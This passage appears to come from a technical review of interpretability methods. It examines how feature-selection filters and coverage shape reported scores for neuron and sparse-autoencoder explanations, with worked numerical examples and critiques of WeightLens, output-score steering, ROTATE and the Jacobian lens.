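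The pass rate also depends on the explainer. Across four language models used as explainers, pass rates for the same weights differed by up to about 30 percentage points, though the sparse models always had higher pass rates. The permitted form of the explanation also affects the result. For example, one weight helps the code model avoid closing a quotation too early. When the Python test could examine only the current token, the best explanation scored −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. The score rose to 0.83 when the test could also examine the previous eight tokens. A weight without a passing explanation may therefore have a simple function that the permitted explanations can't express.

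The choice of denominator can affect coverage more than all of these differences. About 99% of the weights in the code model are zero, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim consider those trivially interpretable. If the zero weights count as explained, coverage is about 99.15% when 15% of the other weights pass, and 99% when none do.

### How much of one feature an explanation fits

A feature can pass a test even though its explanation fits only part of what activates it. Huang and colleagues measured this kind of coverage as recall, which averaged 0.50 for high-scoring explanations.

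Research on image models has measured coverage for separate ranges of activation. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) defines activation coverage as the percentage of a neuron's activations that fall inside image regions with the label. It also defines detection accuracy, the percentage of the labelled regions that produce activations in the chosen range. Activation coverage corresponds to recall and detection accuracy to precision.

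Explanations written from a neuron's strongest activations often don't fit its weaker ones. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), a method for labelling neurons in image models, produced labels that matched the top 0.1% of activating images well, but many images from the top 1% and 5% were only slightly related to the label. Labels for simple properties such as colours fit this wider range better than labels for more complex concepts.

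Giving each activation range its own label raises coverage, but the extra labels may not be informative. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) reports that the labels for a neuron's two lowest ranges applied to almost all the images. A label that fits nearly every image can't help predict which images will produce an activation in that range.

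Kopf and colleagues wrote explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons from passages in each quarter of the activation range. When they used the best of five explanations for each neuron, the score was 0.85 for the top quarter, 0.74 for each of the middle quarters and 0.69 for the lowest. Explanations shuffled between neurons scored 0.65, so those from the lowest quarter were barely better than unrelated ones. However, an accurate explanation of text that hardly activates the neuron could score badly on this test, because such text may activate it no more than the control text does.

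### How many predictions the explained parts account for

Even perfect explanations of every neuron might not explain much of what a model does, because neurons act together. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured coverage over a set of prompts, as the share of the model's predictions that small groups of neurons could account for.

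They ran ten million prompts through Llama-3.1-8B and estimated which five neurons in each layer most affected each prediction. They then grouped neurons that appeared together more often than chance would predict, with at most 128 neurons in a group. A group explains a prediction on a new prompt if it passes three tests in the same set of layers:

| Neurons removed from those layers | Required KL divergence from the normal prediction |
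|---|---|
| The group | at least 0.7 |
| All MLP neurons except the group | at most 0.2 |
| All MLP neurons, including the group | at least 0.7 |

The last two tests leave in place a few neurons that matter on a large share of prompts. Together, the tests show that the layers matter for the prediction, that the group alone can produce most of the layers' effect on it, and that the layers can't do so without the group.

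One group of six neurons makes the model more likely to follow "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. Removing the six gave a median KL divergence of 4.99 on random prompts ending in "an". Keeping them and removing nearly all of the other 86,010 neurons in their layers gave a median of 0.053.

Groups passed the tests on 10.3% of new prompts. Shuffling neurons between groups, keeping each group's size and layers the same, gave a random baseline of about 3%. With thousands of groups, some will pass even if their members don't belong together, so only about 7 of the 10 percentage points clearly depend on finding the right groups.

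A prompt counts towards the 10.3% if a group accounts for the contribution of just one of the 32 layers, so the explanations are partial. Coverage falls to 8.7% if one group has to account for at least four layers, and to 3.3% if it has to account for at least twelve.

Counting groups would give a different impression from counting prompts. Groups about grammar make up 2.9% of those that Shilov and colleagues classified, but account for 15.3% of the prompts that the classified groups explain. Groups about topics such as football make up 9.0% of the classified groups and account for 3.0% of those prompts. A method could therefore explain many features but few predictions, or the reverse.

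The three tests don't use written explanations. A language model described the groups afterwards, and Shilov and colleagues warn that its labels may be wrong or too broad, so the share of predictions with an accurate written explanation could be lower than 10.3%.

### The accuracy-coverage curve

When researchers choose which features to keep, their strictness affects both the average score and the coverage. Selective classification, the study of models that may decline to answer, has a standard way to describe this. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines coverage as the probability that a model answers, and selective risk as its average error when it does. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) notes that rejecting more cases can reduce the risk but also reduces coverage.

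For explanations, a filter takes the place of the decision to answer. Suppose a model has N features. Feature i has a filter value f_i, such as the strength of its link to particular output tokens, and an explanation with score s_i. If the filter keeps the N_τ features whose value is at least τ, then

coverage C(τ) = N_τ / N

retained accuracy A(τ) = (sum of s_i over the retained features) / N_τ

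*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses the same formula for coverage but averages errors instead of scores. Plotting A against C for every value of τ gives the accuracy-coverage curve. At full coverage, the curve's value is the average for all features. The curve is roughly flat if the filter is unrelated to explanation quality, and rises as coverage falls if the filter is useful.

When neurons are filtered by explanation score, their average score can't fall as the filter becomes stricter. OpenAI counted neurons as well explained only if they scored at least 0.8, so their average had to be at least 0.8. The informative figure is the coverage, which was 0.3% of neurons.

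*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose a point on such a curve. A researcher can set a limit on risk and find the highest coverage, or set a minimum coverage and find the lowest risk. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which applies selective prediction to identifying molecules, reports coverage at a target risk and the area under the whole risk-coverage curve. Reporting the area prevents a researcher from choosing only the threshold at which a method looks best.

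### The same explanations with a higher average

Take a model with 10,000 features. The explanations of 3,000 features score 0.85 each and those of the other 7,000 score 0.55, so the average is

(3,000 × 0.85 + 7,000 × 0.55) / 10,000 = 0.64

A filter keeps 2,400 of the higher-scoring features and 600 of the others. Coverage is now 30%, and retained accuracy is

(2,400 × 0.85 + 600 × 0.55) / 3,000 = 0.79

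The average has risen by 0.15, but every explanation has the same words and the same score as before. This is a pure selection effect. Making the filter stricter or looser might give these results:

| Features kept at 0.85 | Features kept at 0.55 | Coverage | Retained accuracy | Best possible at this coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 10% | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| 2,400 | 600 | 30% | 0.79 | 0.85 |
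| 2,800 | 3,200 | 60% | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 3,000 | 7,000 | 100% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A random filter would give an average of about 0.64 in every row. At 30% coverage, this filter therefore raises the average by 0.15, out of a possible 0.21. It is good at finding well-explained features, but it does not improve the explanations of the 7,000 features it leaves out. Those explanations average 0.58 and include 600 of the good ones.

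Coverage and accuracy on the retained features don't determine the overall average. If a paper reports only 30% coverage and an average score of 0.79 on the retained features, and scores run from 0 to 1, the average for all features could be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.94. Scoring a random sample of the excluded features would narrow this range considerably.

Selection can also be unintentional. van der Ben and colleagues found that requiring exactly ten activating passages per feature removed 51% of the features sampled from Apertus-8B. The choice of text also affects how many features remain. Of the features sampled from Pythia-160M, 258 had at least one activating passage in a broad mixture of text, but only 215 did in Wikipedia. Their reporting checklist for future papers includes the text, the sampling method, the number of draws, the explainer and a measure of stability. It omits the number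 of features left, although their own results show that this number can fall by half before scoring begins.

When researchers select features by a noisy score, the intraclass correlation between draws, ρ, gives a rough idea of how much of the apparent gain will disappear on new text. If m is the average for all features, a simple linear estimate of a selected feature's next score is

m + ρ(s − m)

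where s is the score that led to its selection. Take the ρ of 0.18 for detection on Pythia-160M. If the overall average is 0.67 and the selected features average 0.90, their expected average on a new draw is only about 0.71. Researchers can avoid reporting the inflated figure by selecting features on one set of passages and scoring them on another.

### Separating selection from improvement

Now suppose that a new method both rewrites the explanations and applies the filter. Its authors report a score of 0.82, compared with 0.64 for the old method. To find out how much of this gain comes from better explanations, one has to score the old explanations on the features that the new method retained:

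| | All 10,000 features | The 3,000 retained features |
|---|---|---|
| Old explanations | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| New explanations | 0.62 | 0.82 |

The reported gain then splits into two parts:

0.82 − 0.64 = (0.79 − 0.64) + (0.82 − 0.79)

The selection effect is 0.15 and the real improvement on the retained features is 0.03, so five-sixths of the gain comes from leaving features out.

The comparison on retained features doesn't show which method is better overall. In this example, the new explanations average 0.53 on the excluded features, compared with 0.58 for the old ones. The old method is better for explaining the whole model, but the new one is better if only the retained features matter.

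The comparison is fair only if the choice of features doesn't depend on either method's scores. If researchers keep the features on which the new explanations scored best, they also keep scores that were high partly by chance, and the old explanations will look worse than they are. Both sets of explanations also need the same test passages and the same judge.

The methods being compared also need the same number of attempts. Kopf and colleagues avoided a selection effect between methods by comparing them on the same randomly chosen features, 60 for most models. But PRISM still had five attempts while the older methods had one, and a control experiment in the same paper shows how much extra attempts can raise a score. Explanations shuffled between GPT-2 XL neurons averaged 0.52, close to chance, but the best of five shuffled explanations averaged 0.65. That is about the same as the 0.64 for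 OpenAI's single explanations, which were written for the right neurons.

### Finding a feature and ruling out a behaviour

Low coverage does little harm when a researcher needs only one feature that works, for example to steer a model towards a topic. In the example with 10,000 features, 80% of the retained explanations are good, compared with 30% of all explanations. A researcher checking features at random would find a good explanation after 1.25 attempts on average with the filter, and 3.3 without it. The researcher can then test the chosen feature directly, and the 7,000 excluded features do not affect the result. Setting a high standard of accuracy makes sense here, even if coverage is low.

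Showing that a model lacks some behaviour is much harder. OpenAI hopes that explanations will eventually help to reveal behaviours such as dishonesty. Suppose an auditor thinks it 50% likely that a model has a feature for deceiving users, and searches the explanations for one. If the search would find such a feature 30% of the time, and never raises a false alarm, then finding nothing lowers the probability only to

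(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) = 41%

With a 95% chance of finding the feature, the same result would lower it to about 5%.

Coverage of 30% doesn't guarantee even a 30% chance of finding the feature, because the explanation might describe only the feature's strongest activations and omit the ones that matter. Filters also exclude some kinds of feature more than others. A filter that keeps only features strongly linked to particular output tokens may never keep a feature that works mainly through later layers. In that case, finding nothing would leave the auditor's estimate at 50%.

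Switching off one relevant feature may not remove a behaviour. Shilov and colleagues tested their "an" group of six neurons on 100 prompts, with nearly all the other neurons in the same layers removed. Removing any one of the six hardly changed the prediction, because the others compensated, but removing all six changed it greatly. Someone testing the neurons one at a time could wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

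An auditor therefore needs to start with the behaviour and check how much of it the known parts explain, including on prompts where it is rare. Shilov and colleagues caution that their method can miss a group of neurons because the data contain too few relevant prompts, because the influence estimates leave out some of its neurons, or because the grouping step separates them. The method also examines only the last token of each prompt, so it can't find a mechanism that depends on neurons at several positions. The roughly 90% of prompts without an explanation may involve small groups that the method missed, or computations spread over too many neurons for any small group to explain.

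## Filtering features by the output tokens they favour

An output-token filter keeps the features whose vocabulary projections have a clear theme, such as five spellings of "hair". Researchers use such filters because a feature with strong links to a few tokens is easier to describe in a short phrase and often easier to steer with. Some filters measure these links from the weights alone, while others amplify the feature and check whether the tokens become more likely.

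### A token that stands out from the vocabulary

WeightLens, which Golimblevskaia and colleagues built for transcoder features, writes explanations without an explainer model or a collection of text. It looks for tokens whose scores are far above the average. If s_t is the entry for token t in a projection, its z-score is

z_t = (s_t − mean of all entries) / (standard deviation of all entries)

WeightLens calculates two projections for each feature. One is the usual vocabulary projection of the output vector. The other multiplies the input vector by the embedding matrix, which holds each token's initial vector, and suggests which tokens activate the feature. For both projections, the z-score threshold for an outlier token is 4 in GPT-2 and 4.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B.

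A feature can also respond to a token indirectly, through features in earlier layers. WeightLens therefore compares the feature's input vector with the output vectors of all earlier features, selects the connections with a z-score above 3, and uses the activating tokens of those features. For example, one Gemma feature in layer 20 activates on the word "all". The tokens at the top of its own embedding projection are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activate it. But it has a very strong connection to a feature in layer 18 whose projection favours "All", "all" and "ALL", so WeightLens can still find "all".

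In its last step, WeightLens runs the subject model on each candidate token by itself and keeps only the tokens that activate the feature. This test doesn't work for output tokens, because running the model on "week" shows whether "week" activates the feature, not whether the feature promotes "week". Golimblevskaia and colleagues warn that the output tokens may be noisy and treat them as an optional addition.

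WeightLens therefore explains a feature only if at least one input token passes the check. It leaves out features that need several words of context to become active, even if their lists of promoted tokens are striking.

### How many tokens pass by chance

A z-score of 4 sounds strict, but a vocabulary contains a great many tokens. As an illustration, suppose that a feature's output vector is random and that its projected scores are independent and normally distributed. Each token then has a probability of about 0.00003 of scoring above 4. With GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, about 1.6 would pass by chance. The same calculation for the other two models gives lower figures:

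| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Threshold | Expected tokens above it | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 4 | 1.6 | 80% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 256,000 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 58% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 128,256 | 4.5 | 0.4 | 35% |

Under these assumptions, a filter that required one outlying output token would keep 80% of random vectors in GPT-2. Reducing that share to 5% would require a threshold of about 4.75.

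The threshold of 3 for connections to earlier features lets far more through by chance. Each layer of the Gemma transcoders has about 16,000 features, so about 22 in each earlier layer would pass by chance, or roughly 440 in total for a feature in layer 20. Without the check on input tokens, most of the borrowed candidates could easily be noise.

Real logits differ from this illustration in several ways. Related tokens have similar columns in the unembedding matrix, so if "hair" scores highly, "Hair" and "hairs" probably will too. The expected number of outliers stays the same, but they occur in clusters, so many random vectors would have none and a few would have a whole family of related words. A list with a clear theme is therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent tokens would be.

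The columns also differ in length, and a random vector produces larger scores, positive and negative, for tokens with longer columns. Avrahamy and colleagues had to exclude "glitch tokens", which the model has hardly been trained on and whose vectors can have extreme lengths. If 50 tokens in GPT-2 had columns three times as long as the others, each would pass the threshold of 4 for about 9% of random vectors, and the expected number of outliers would rise from 1.6 to about 6. The same few tokens would keep appearing in the lists for unrelated features.

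Training also gives features directions that are far from random, which the filter is meant to detect. To separate this signal from the effects of the vocabulary, researchers could project a few thousand random vectors through the model's real unembedding matrix and count the outliers. This would preserve the lengths and similarities of the matrix's columns. They could then set each model's threshold to give a chosen false-positive rate, which a fixed z-score doesn't provide.

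### What WeightLens keeps

WeightLens produced a checked explanation for 58.8% of transcoder features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma and 25.4% in Llama. The coverage of "up to 58.8%" in the paper's conclusion is therefore for GPT-2, the oldest and smallest of the three models. GPT-2 also had the lowest threshold, which may explain some of the difference.

Coverage also varies with depth. Early layers have many features that respond reliably to single tokens. In Gemma and Llama, coverage drops in the middle layers and partly recovers later. Few features in layer 12 of Gemma pass the filter, because most depend heavily on context. In layer 21, many of the retained features link a word to a likely next word, as in "apologize for" and "will be". GPT-2 doesn't show the drop in the middle layers. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suspect the difference comes from how newer models represent token positions.

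They then scored about 250 Gemma features in each of ten layers with FADE, the set of four measures from Puri and colleagues. The figures below are averages over the ten layers. MaxAct* generates explanations from strongly activating passages in a collection of 2.3 billion tokens.

| Explanation | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeightLens, input tokens only | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
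| WeightLens with output tokens | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| The same, rewritten by a language model | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Neuronpedia | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| MaxAct* | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.04 |

Adding output tokens lowered clarity in all ten layers and hardly changed anything else. The drop in clarity makes sense, because a language model that writes test passages from the explanation will now include words that the feature promotes, and these often don't activate it. Faithfulness stayed at about 0.04 whatever the explanation, though one would expect output tokens to improve it, since it is the only one of the four measures that concerns effects on the output. Changing one transcoder feature rarely alters the model's text much, so this test can't show whether the output tokens were right.

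WeightLens explanations have lower purity because the check discards words that activate a feature only in context. For example, Neuronpedia describes one feature in layer 3 of Gemma as responding to Python code that uses matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. An earlier feature for "plots" and "plotted" feeds strongly into it, but neither word activates the layer 3 feature without surrounding code. WeightLens therefore discards both words and keeps "receptor", which activates the feature on its own. The resulting explanation is true but omits the feature's response to code.

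The filter also selects features that are easier to explain by any method. Golimblevskaia and colleagues report that where WeightLens fails, explanations written from activating passages also do poorly. Their scores give an idea of the size of this effect. They compared Neuronpedia's explanations with WeightLens in one experiment and with CircuitLens, a method for features that depend on context, in another. In four of the ten layers, Neuronpedia's scores are identical in the two experiments. In the other six, its clarity is higher in the WeightLens experiment:

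| Average clarity over the six layers | CircuitLens experiment | WeightLens experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| MaxAct* | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| WeightLens, input tokens only | – | 0.65 |

The most likely reason is that the experiments used different features in those layers, since WeightLens can be scored only on features it has explained. If so, restricting the sample raised Neuronpedia's average by 0.11 with no change to its explanations. Comparing WeightLens's 0.65 with Neuronpedia's 0.37 would then show a gain of 0.28, but about two-fifths of it would come from the choice of features. Golimblevskaia and colleagues avoid this mistake by comparing the methods within each experiment, where WeightLens still leads by 0.17.

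### Checking that the tokens become more likely

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) supply the check on output tokens that WeightLens lacks. They study learned features of the residual stream in the Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They calculate two scores for each feature from the top 20 tokens in its vocabulary projection.

The input score compares the list with the text that activates the feature. Arad and colleagues collect between 20 and 100 strongly activating sentences and note the most activating token in each. The score is the share of these tokens that appear in the list of 20.

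The output score measures an effect. They run the model on the neutral opening "In my experience," and amplify the feature by ten times the activation of the strongest feature present. They then find the token from the list that now ranks highest among the model's predictions. If it has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary has V tokens, they calculate

P = (1 − r/V) · p

The output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without amplification. In practice, the score is close to a probability, because even a rank of 1,000 among 256,000 tokens multiplies p by 0.996. A score of 0.01 therefore means that the most probable of the 20 tokens has a probability of about 1% when the feature is very strongly amplified.

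Two features show why the measurement is needed. Both have projections with a perfectly clear theme:

| | Layer 8 feature | Layer 22 feature |
|---|---|---|
| Highest tokens in the projection | "PRIMARY", "Primary", "primary" | "hair", "Hair", "hairs" |
| Input score | 0.82 | 0 |
| Output score | 0.000005 | 0.81 |
| Continuation of "She saw" with moderate steering | "a teacher who was responsible for teaching her son" | a girl whose hair is "a mess" |
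| Continuation with strong steering | "school" over and over | "hair" over and over |

A filter based only on the projection would keep both features. But amplifying the layer 8 feature makes the model continue as if "primary" had just appeared, so it writes "school" rather than "primary". The projection shows the word the feature responds to. Gemma uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so an early feature that writes in the direction of a word already in the text will have that word at the top of its projection.

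Arad and colleagues calculated both scores for 100 random features in every layer, a total of 2,600 in the smaller model and 4,200 in the larger. In the first half of each model, features tend to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reverses. Features in the layers between mostly score low on both. Few features score high on both, and those that do often complete a fixed phrase. One has "contact" at the top of its list and makes the model write "lenses", which is further down. Another has "long" at the top and makes the model write "term".

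### Steering scores before and after filtering

To test whether the output score identifies features that are good for steering, Arad and colleagues amplified each feature while the models continued 50 short openings for up to 20 tokens. They counted how many times any of the feature's 20 tokens appeared in a continuation. Without a filter, the average count was between 0.5 and 0.6. About 60% of the features had an output score below 0.01, and dropping them raised the average by about 0.4. With a threshold of 0.9, the average was 1.1 to 1.4. Random subsets of the same size did not significantly improve the average.

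Ignoring the early layers would give a good part of this gain without calculating any output scores, since features from the later layers alone averaged about 0.8. Applying the filter within the later layers raised the average further, to between 1.1 and 1.4.

A harder test used AxBench, a benchmark that measures how well a method steers a model towards a given concept. The researchers took 1,000 pairs of a concept and a matching feature from layers 20 and 31 of the instruction-tuned version of the larger Gemma model. A language model rated each reply, and the ratings were combined into a score out of 2 in the same way as in Wang and colleagues' steering score.

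| Features used | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All, as published by AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, in the new experiment | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| Output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Prompting instead of steering, as published by AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

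The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues report compares their filtered scores with AxBench's published ones. Their unfiltered scores were already much higher than the published ones, perhaps because they sampled different instructions or because the rating model is unstable. The strictest filter raised their average score by a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31, relative to their unfiltered scores.

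The table of AxBench results doesn't give the share of features that passed each threshold, but the averages put an upper limit on it. The layer 20 features that passed the 0.1 threshold averaged 0.546. If they made up a share C of all the layer 20 features, the average for all of them must be at least 0.546 × C, because no score can be below zero. That average was 0.293, so C can't exceed 54%. For layer 31 the limit is 82%.

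In layer 20, then, the filter dropped at least 46% of the concepts. The other methods in the benchmark had to attempt every concept, including those for which the sparse autoencoder has no feature with a high output score. This weakens the conclusion that filtered features perform about as well as supervised methods, which learn from labelled examples of each concept. If every dropped concept scored zero, the filtered features would average no more than the unfiltered ones.

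### Projections with a few extreme tokens

Thresholds treat tokens one at a time. Avrahamy and colleagues instead use kurtosis, which measures how much of a distribution's variation comes from extreme values:

kurtosis = average over all tokens of z_t⁴

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. In a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, ten tokens at 12 standard deviations from the mean would raise it to about 6.7. Kurtosis raises each deviation to the fourth power, which removes its sign, so strongly suppressed tokens count as much as strongly promoted ones.

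Avrahamy and colleagues tested whether kurtosis identifies neurons with a single meaning, using MLP neurons that earlier researchers had labelled "concept vectors". The median concept vector had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B. In the Llama model, a filter with its cut-off at that median would keep 10% of the random neurons and lose half of the concept vectors. The evidence is also partly circular, because a clear theme in the vocabulary projection is one of the properties that define concept vectors. It isn't wholly circular, since removing these neurons makes a model worse at producing knowledge about the concepts.

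Avrahamy and colleagues don't discard the neurons with low kurtosis. They suppose that such a neuron mixes several directions, each with high kurtosis, and their method, ROTATE, tries to separate them. For a weight vector w, it searches for a rotated vector v that minimises

−λ log(1 + kurtosis of v's projection) + 1 − cos(v, w)

The first term rewards a projection with a few extreme tokens, the second penalises moving away from w, and λ sets the balance between them. Without the second term, the search could end at a direction with very high kurtosis and no connection to the neuron.

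Each solution is one "vocabulary channel". ROTATE then masks the channel's most extreme tokens and repeats the search to find new themes, 50 times for each weight vector. Together, the channels approximately reconstruct the original vector, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. The search uses only the weights, but the language model that describes a channel in words is given the channel's top 50 tokens and the passages that activate it most.

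Avrahamy and colleagues tested the channels of 100 random neurons in each of four layers. A language model wrote passages to fit each channel's explanation, and the explanation passed if these passages activated the neuron significantly more than neutral ones. The researchers compared the channels with the sparse autoencoder features that aligned best with the same weight vector.

| | Llama, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
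|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE channels, share that passed | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Learned features, better of two kinds of explanation | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Random explanations | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| ROTATE, activating passages matched to the right channel | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

In Gemma, reading off the neuron's highest tokens, masking them and reading off the next ones did no better than chance, so the rotation matters. But between 42% and 54% of the channels failed in three of the four layers. An optimiser that searches for a projection with extreme tokens will usually find one, whether or not the neuron uses that direction.

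The last row of the table concerns coverage within a neuron. A judge saw a passage that activated the neuron and had to pick the matching channel's explanation from five options. Some correct answers will be lucky guesses. If the judge recognised the right explanation in a share k of cases and guessed in the rest, its accuracy would be k + (1 − k)/5, so the measured accuracy implies a k between 36% and 50%. The passages all came from the neuron's 1,000 most activating inputs in a collection of two million tokens, so the result covers only strong activations.

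Combining the channels' explanations worked well over a wider range of activations. On passages ranked from 100th to 500th by activation, a judge preferred the combined ROTATE explanation to the one from Choi and colleagues in 63% to 69% of comparisons. On the top 100 passages, ROTATE was almost level with a simpler method that gives the explainer both the activating passages and the top tokens of the neuron's input vectors. The neurons were sampled at random, so these scores do not benefit from a kurtosis filter. The choice of layers may have helped, because the researchers picked layers that align well with the vocabulary. They added layer 12 of Llama to the comparison of explanations to test the method earlier in the model.

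### Allowing for later layers

The Jacobian lens takes into account what later layers do with a feature's output, so a filter based on it could keep features that a direct projection would drop. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the lens to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words.

Suppose a toy model's residual stream has two numbers, a feature writes w = (1, 0), and the column of U for "year" is (0, 1). The direct projection onto "year" is 0, so a filter would drop the feature. But if later layers add 3 to the second number for each unit of the first, the feature's contribution becomes (1, 3) by the last layer, and its score for "year" is 3. The Jacobian J is the matrix that turns (1, 0) into (1, 3), and the lens applies U to Jw instead of w.

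The lens averages J over many positions in many texts. If later layers add 3 in half of all contexts and subtract 3 in the other half, the average is zero and the feature again seems to have no link to "year". Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that some positions also contribute very noisy values, which corrupt the average. Their improved version sorts activations into clusters, estimates a Jacobian for each cluster and learns weights that mostly discard the bad clusters. It also removes spurious tokens from the readout. The result is still one matrix per layer, so each feature has the same list of tokens in every context.

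These readouts don't work equally well in every model. The LessWrong post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports that the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers tested. The replication first used 30 text sequences, compared with about 1,000 in the original paper, but increasing the number to 150 hardly changed the result. The post also considers whether the lens partly favours common tokens. If so, a filter would keep features because they appear linked to frequent words. The experiment tested the lens on the model's whole state at each position, so it doesn't directly show how the lens performs on the output vectors of single features.

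Results for neurons are more encouraging. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) read neurons' output vectors with the Jacobian lens and tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They found that an output vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

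One of their examples is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that favours the token "John" in two unrelated settings, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Choi and colleagues' explanation of what activates the neuron doesn't mention "John". The neuron's effect on the output is simpler than the range of text that activates it, so a filter on output tokens could recover it even though it looks polysemantic from its activating passages.

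In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons for practical tasks by combining evidence from activating passages, existing explanations and Jacobian-lens readouts. The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered the model about as well as trained methods did. These results cover only neurons selected for particular tasks, so they do not show how many of the model's neurons have an accurate readout.

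### Features that the filters drop

Early-layer features are the largest group at risk of being filtered out. Most of them have output scores near zero in Gemma, so a threshold of 0.01 removes them almost regardless of how well someone could explain what activates them. WeightLens keeps many early features because it checks input tokens instead. Two papers that both describe their retained features as clearly linked to tokens may therefore have kept largely different parts of the model.

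WeightLens mainly loses features that depend on context. For example, a feature in layer 12 of Gemma activates on people or things the text has already mentioned. No single token can activate it reliably, since whether a noun has already been mentioned depends on the passage. Features like this may tell us more about how a model follows a text than features that respond to the token "all".

A rule that keeps only features with a token above z = 4 can also miss features that suppress tokens, because it ignores the most negative z-scores. Arad and colleagues' output score can't detect suppression either, because it is based on an increase in the probability of one of the top 20 tokens. Measuring decreases after the same opening wouldn't help much. If a token has a probability of 0.1% after "In my experience,", suppressing it completely lowers that probability by only 0.1 percentage points.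 The test would need passages in which the token was likely.

A gated neuron can promote tokens that are among the lowest entries of w's projection. The "John" neuron has only negative activations when its gate is open, so "John" is among the lowest entries. A filter that used only the highest entries would miss the neuron's main effect and might keep the neuron for a set of words it never promotes.

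The filter also misses some features whose effects are spread across many tokens. A feature that made thousands of French words slightly more likely could change the language of a reply without any one word reaching a z-score of 4. Other effects take more than one token to appear. A feature in layer 21 of Gemma helps produce phrases such as "the basis of", but a test of only the next token may detect just "the", which has no obvious theme. Golimblevskaia and colleagues found that most of a deep feature's influence falls on the first token the model generates, but that some features affect a longer sequence.

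Connections to later features offer another signal that doesn't require a clear list of tokens. Goel, Kauvar and Turner report in Anthropic's May 2026 *Circuits Updates* that these connections predict which features will steer a model's behaviour.

### Using the same tokens three times

Filtering also causes a problem when the same tokens are used to select a feature, explain it and test the explanation. Suppose a feature passes the filter because "hair", "Hair" and "hairs" are at the top of its projection. The explainer receives this list and writes "promotes words for hair". The researchers then amplify the feature and count how often the model writes "hair". If the feature is near the last layer, amplifying it strongly enough will almost inevitably raise the logits of these tokens, because the projection is the feature's direct contribution to those logits. The high score shows that the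 explainer copied the list correctly, but not how strongly the feature activates in ordinary text or whether it promotes words for hair there.

Arad and colleagues' first steering test has this problem. The researchers measure success by counting the same 20 tokens that define the output score. They also choose the steering strength for each feature partly by how often those tokens appear. A feature has a high output score when steering it strongly makes a listed token more likely, so we should expect longer continuations to contain more of those tokens. The AxBench test is more independent because a judge rates whether the reply expresses a concept. The improvement there is smaller, but it is better evidence that the filter finds useful features.

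Avrahamy and colleagues' test of output channels is also circular, but less so. They removed one channel from a neuron's output vector, had the model describe the remaining vector in words, and counted how many tokens in the description came from that channel's top 50. The count fell by 87% to 90%. A large fall was likely, because removing a channel subtracts the direction that defines its top 50. Removing a different channel of the same neuron raised the count by 14% to 24%. This more useful comparison shows that the channels are separate, but not that they matter in ordinary text.

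Researchers who use existing explanations may not notice that the explainer was shown the same tokens they used to filter the features. If they filter features by their logits and then score explanations from one of the Neuronpedia prompts that include top logits, the retained features are easier to explain and are also the ones for which the explainer received the most helpful evidence. Generating new explanations of the same features without the logits in the prompt would show how much of the score depends on the logits.

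Testing an explanation on evidence that played no part in selecting the feature avoids this circularity. Researchers can test a claim about what activates a feature on new passages of natural text, and FADE's first three measures are independent of the output projection in this sense. To test a claim about the output, they can reduce the feature's activation in passages where it is naturally active and check whether the predicted words become less likely. This test uses activations the model really produces, and an explanation can fail it even if it repeats the projection perfectly.

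### Sorting features by type

The scores that drive a filter can also decide how to explain each feature. Arad and colleagues use theirs to categorise features and don't write explanations, but their two scores suggest a natural division:

| Input score | Output score | Form of explanation | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | "activates on X" | detection on natural text, with hard negatives |
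| Low | High | "makes X more likely" | steering, or reducing the feature where it is active |
| High | High | "after X, makes Y more likely" | one test for each half |
| Low | Low | the pattern of context that activates it, or its role in a circuit | activation tests, and interventions on groups of features |
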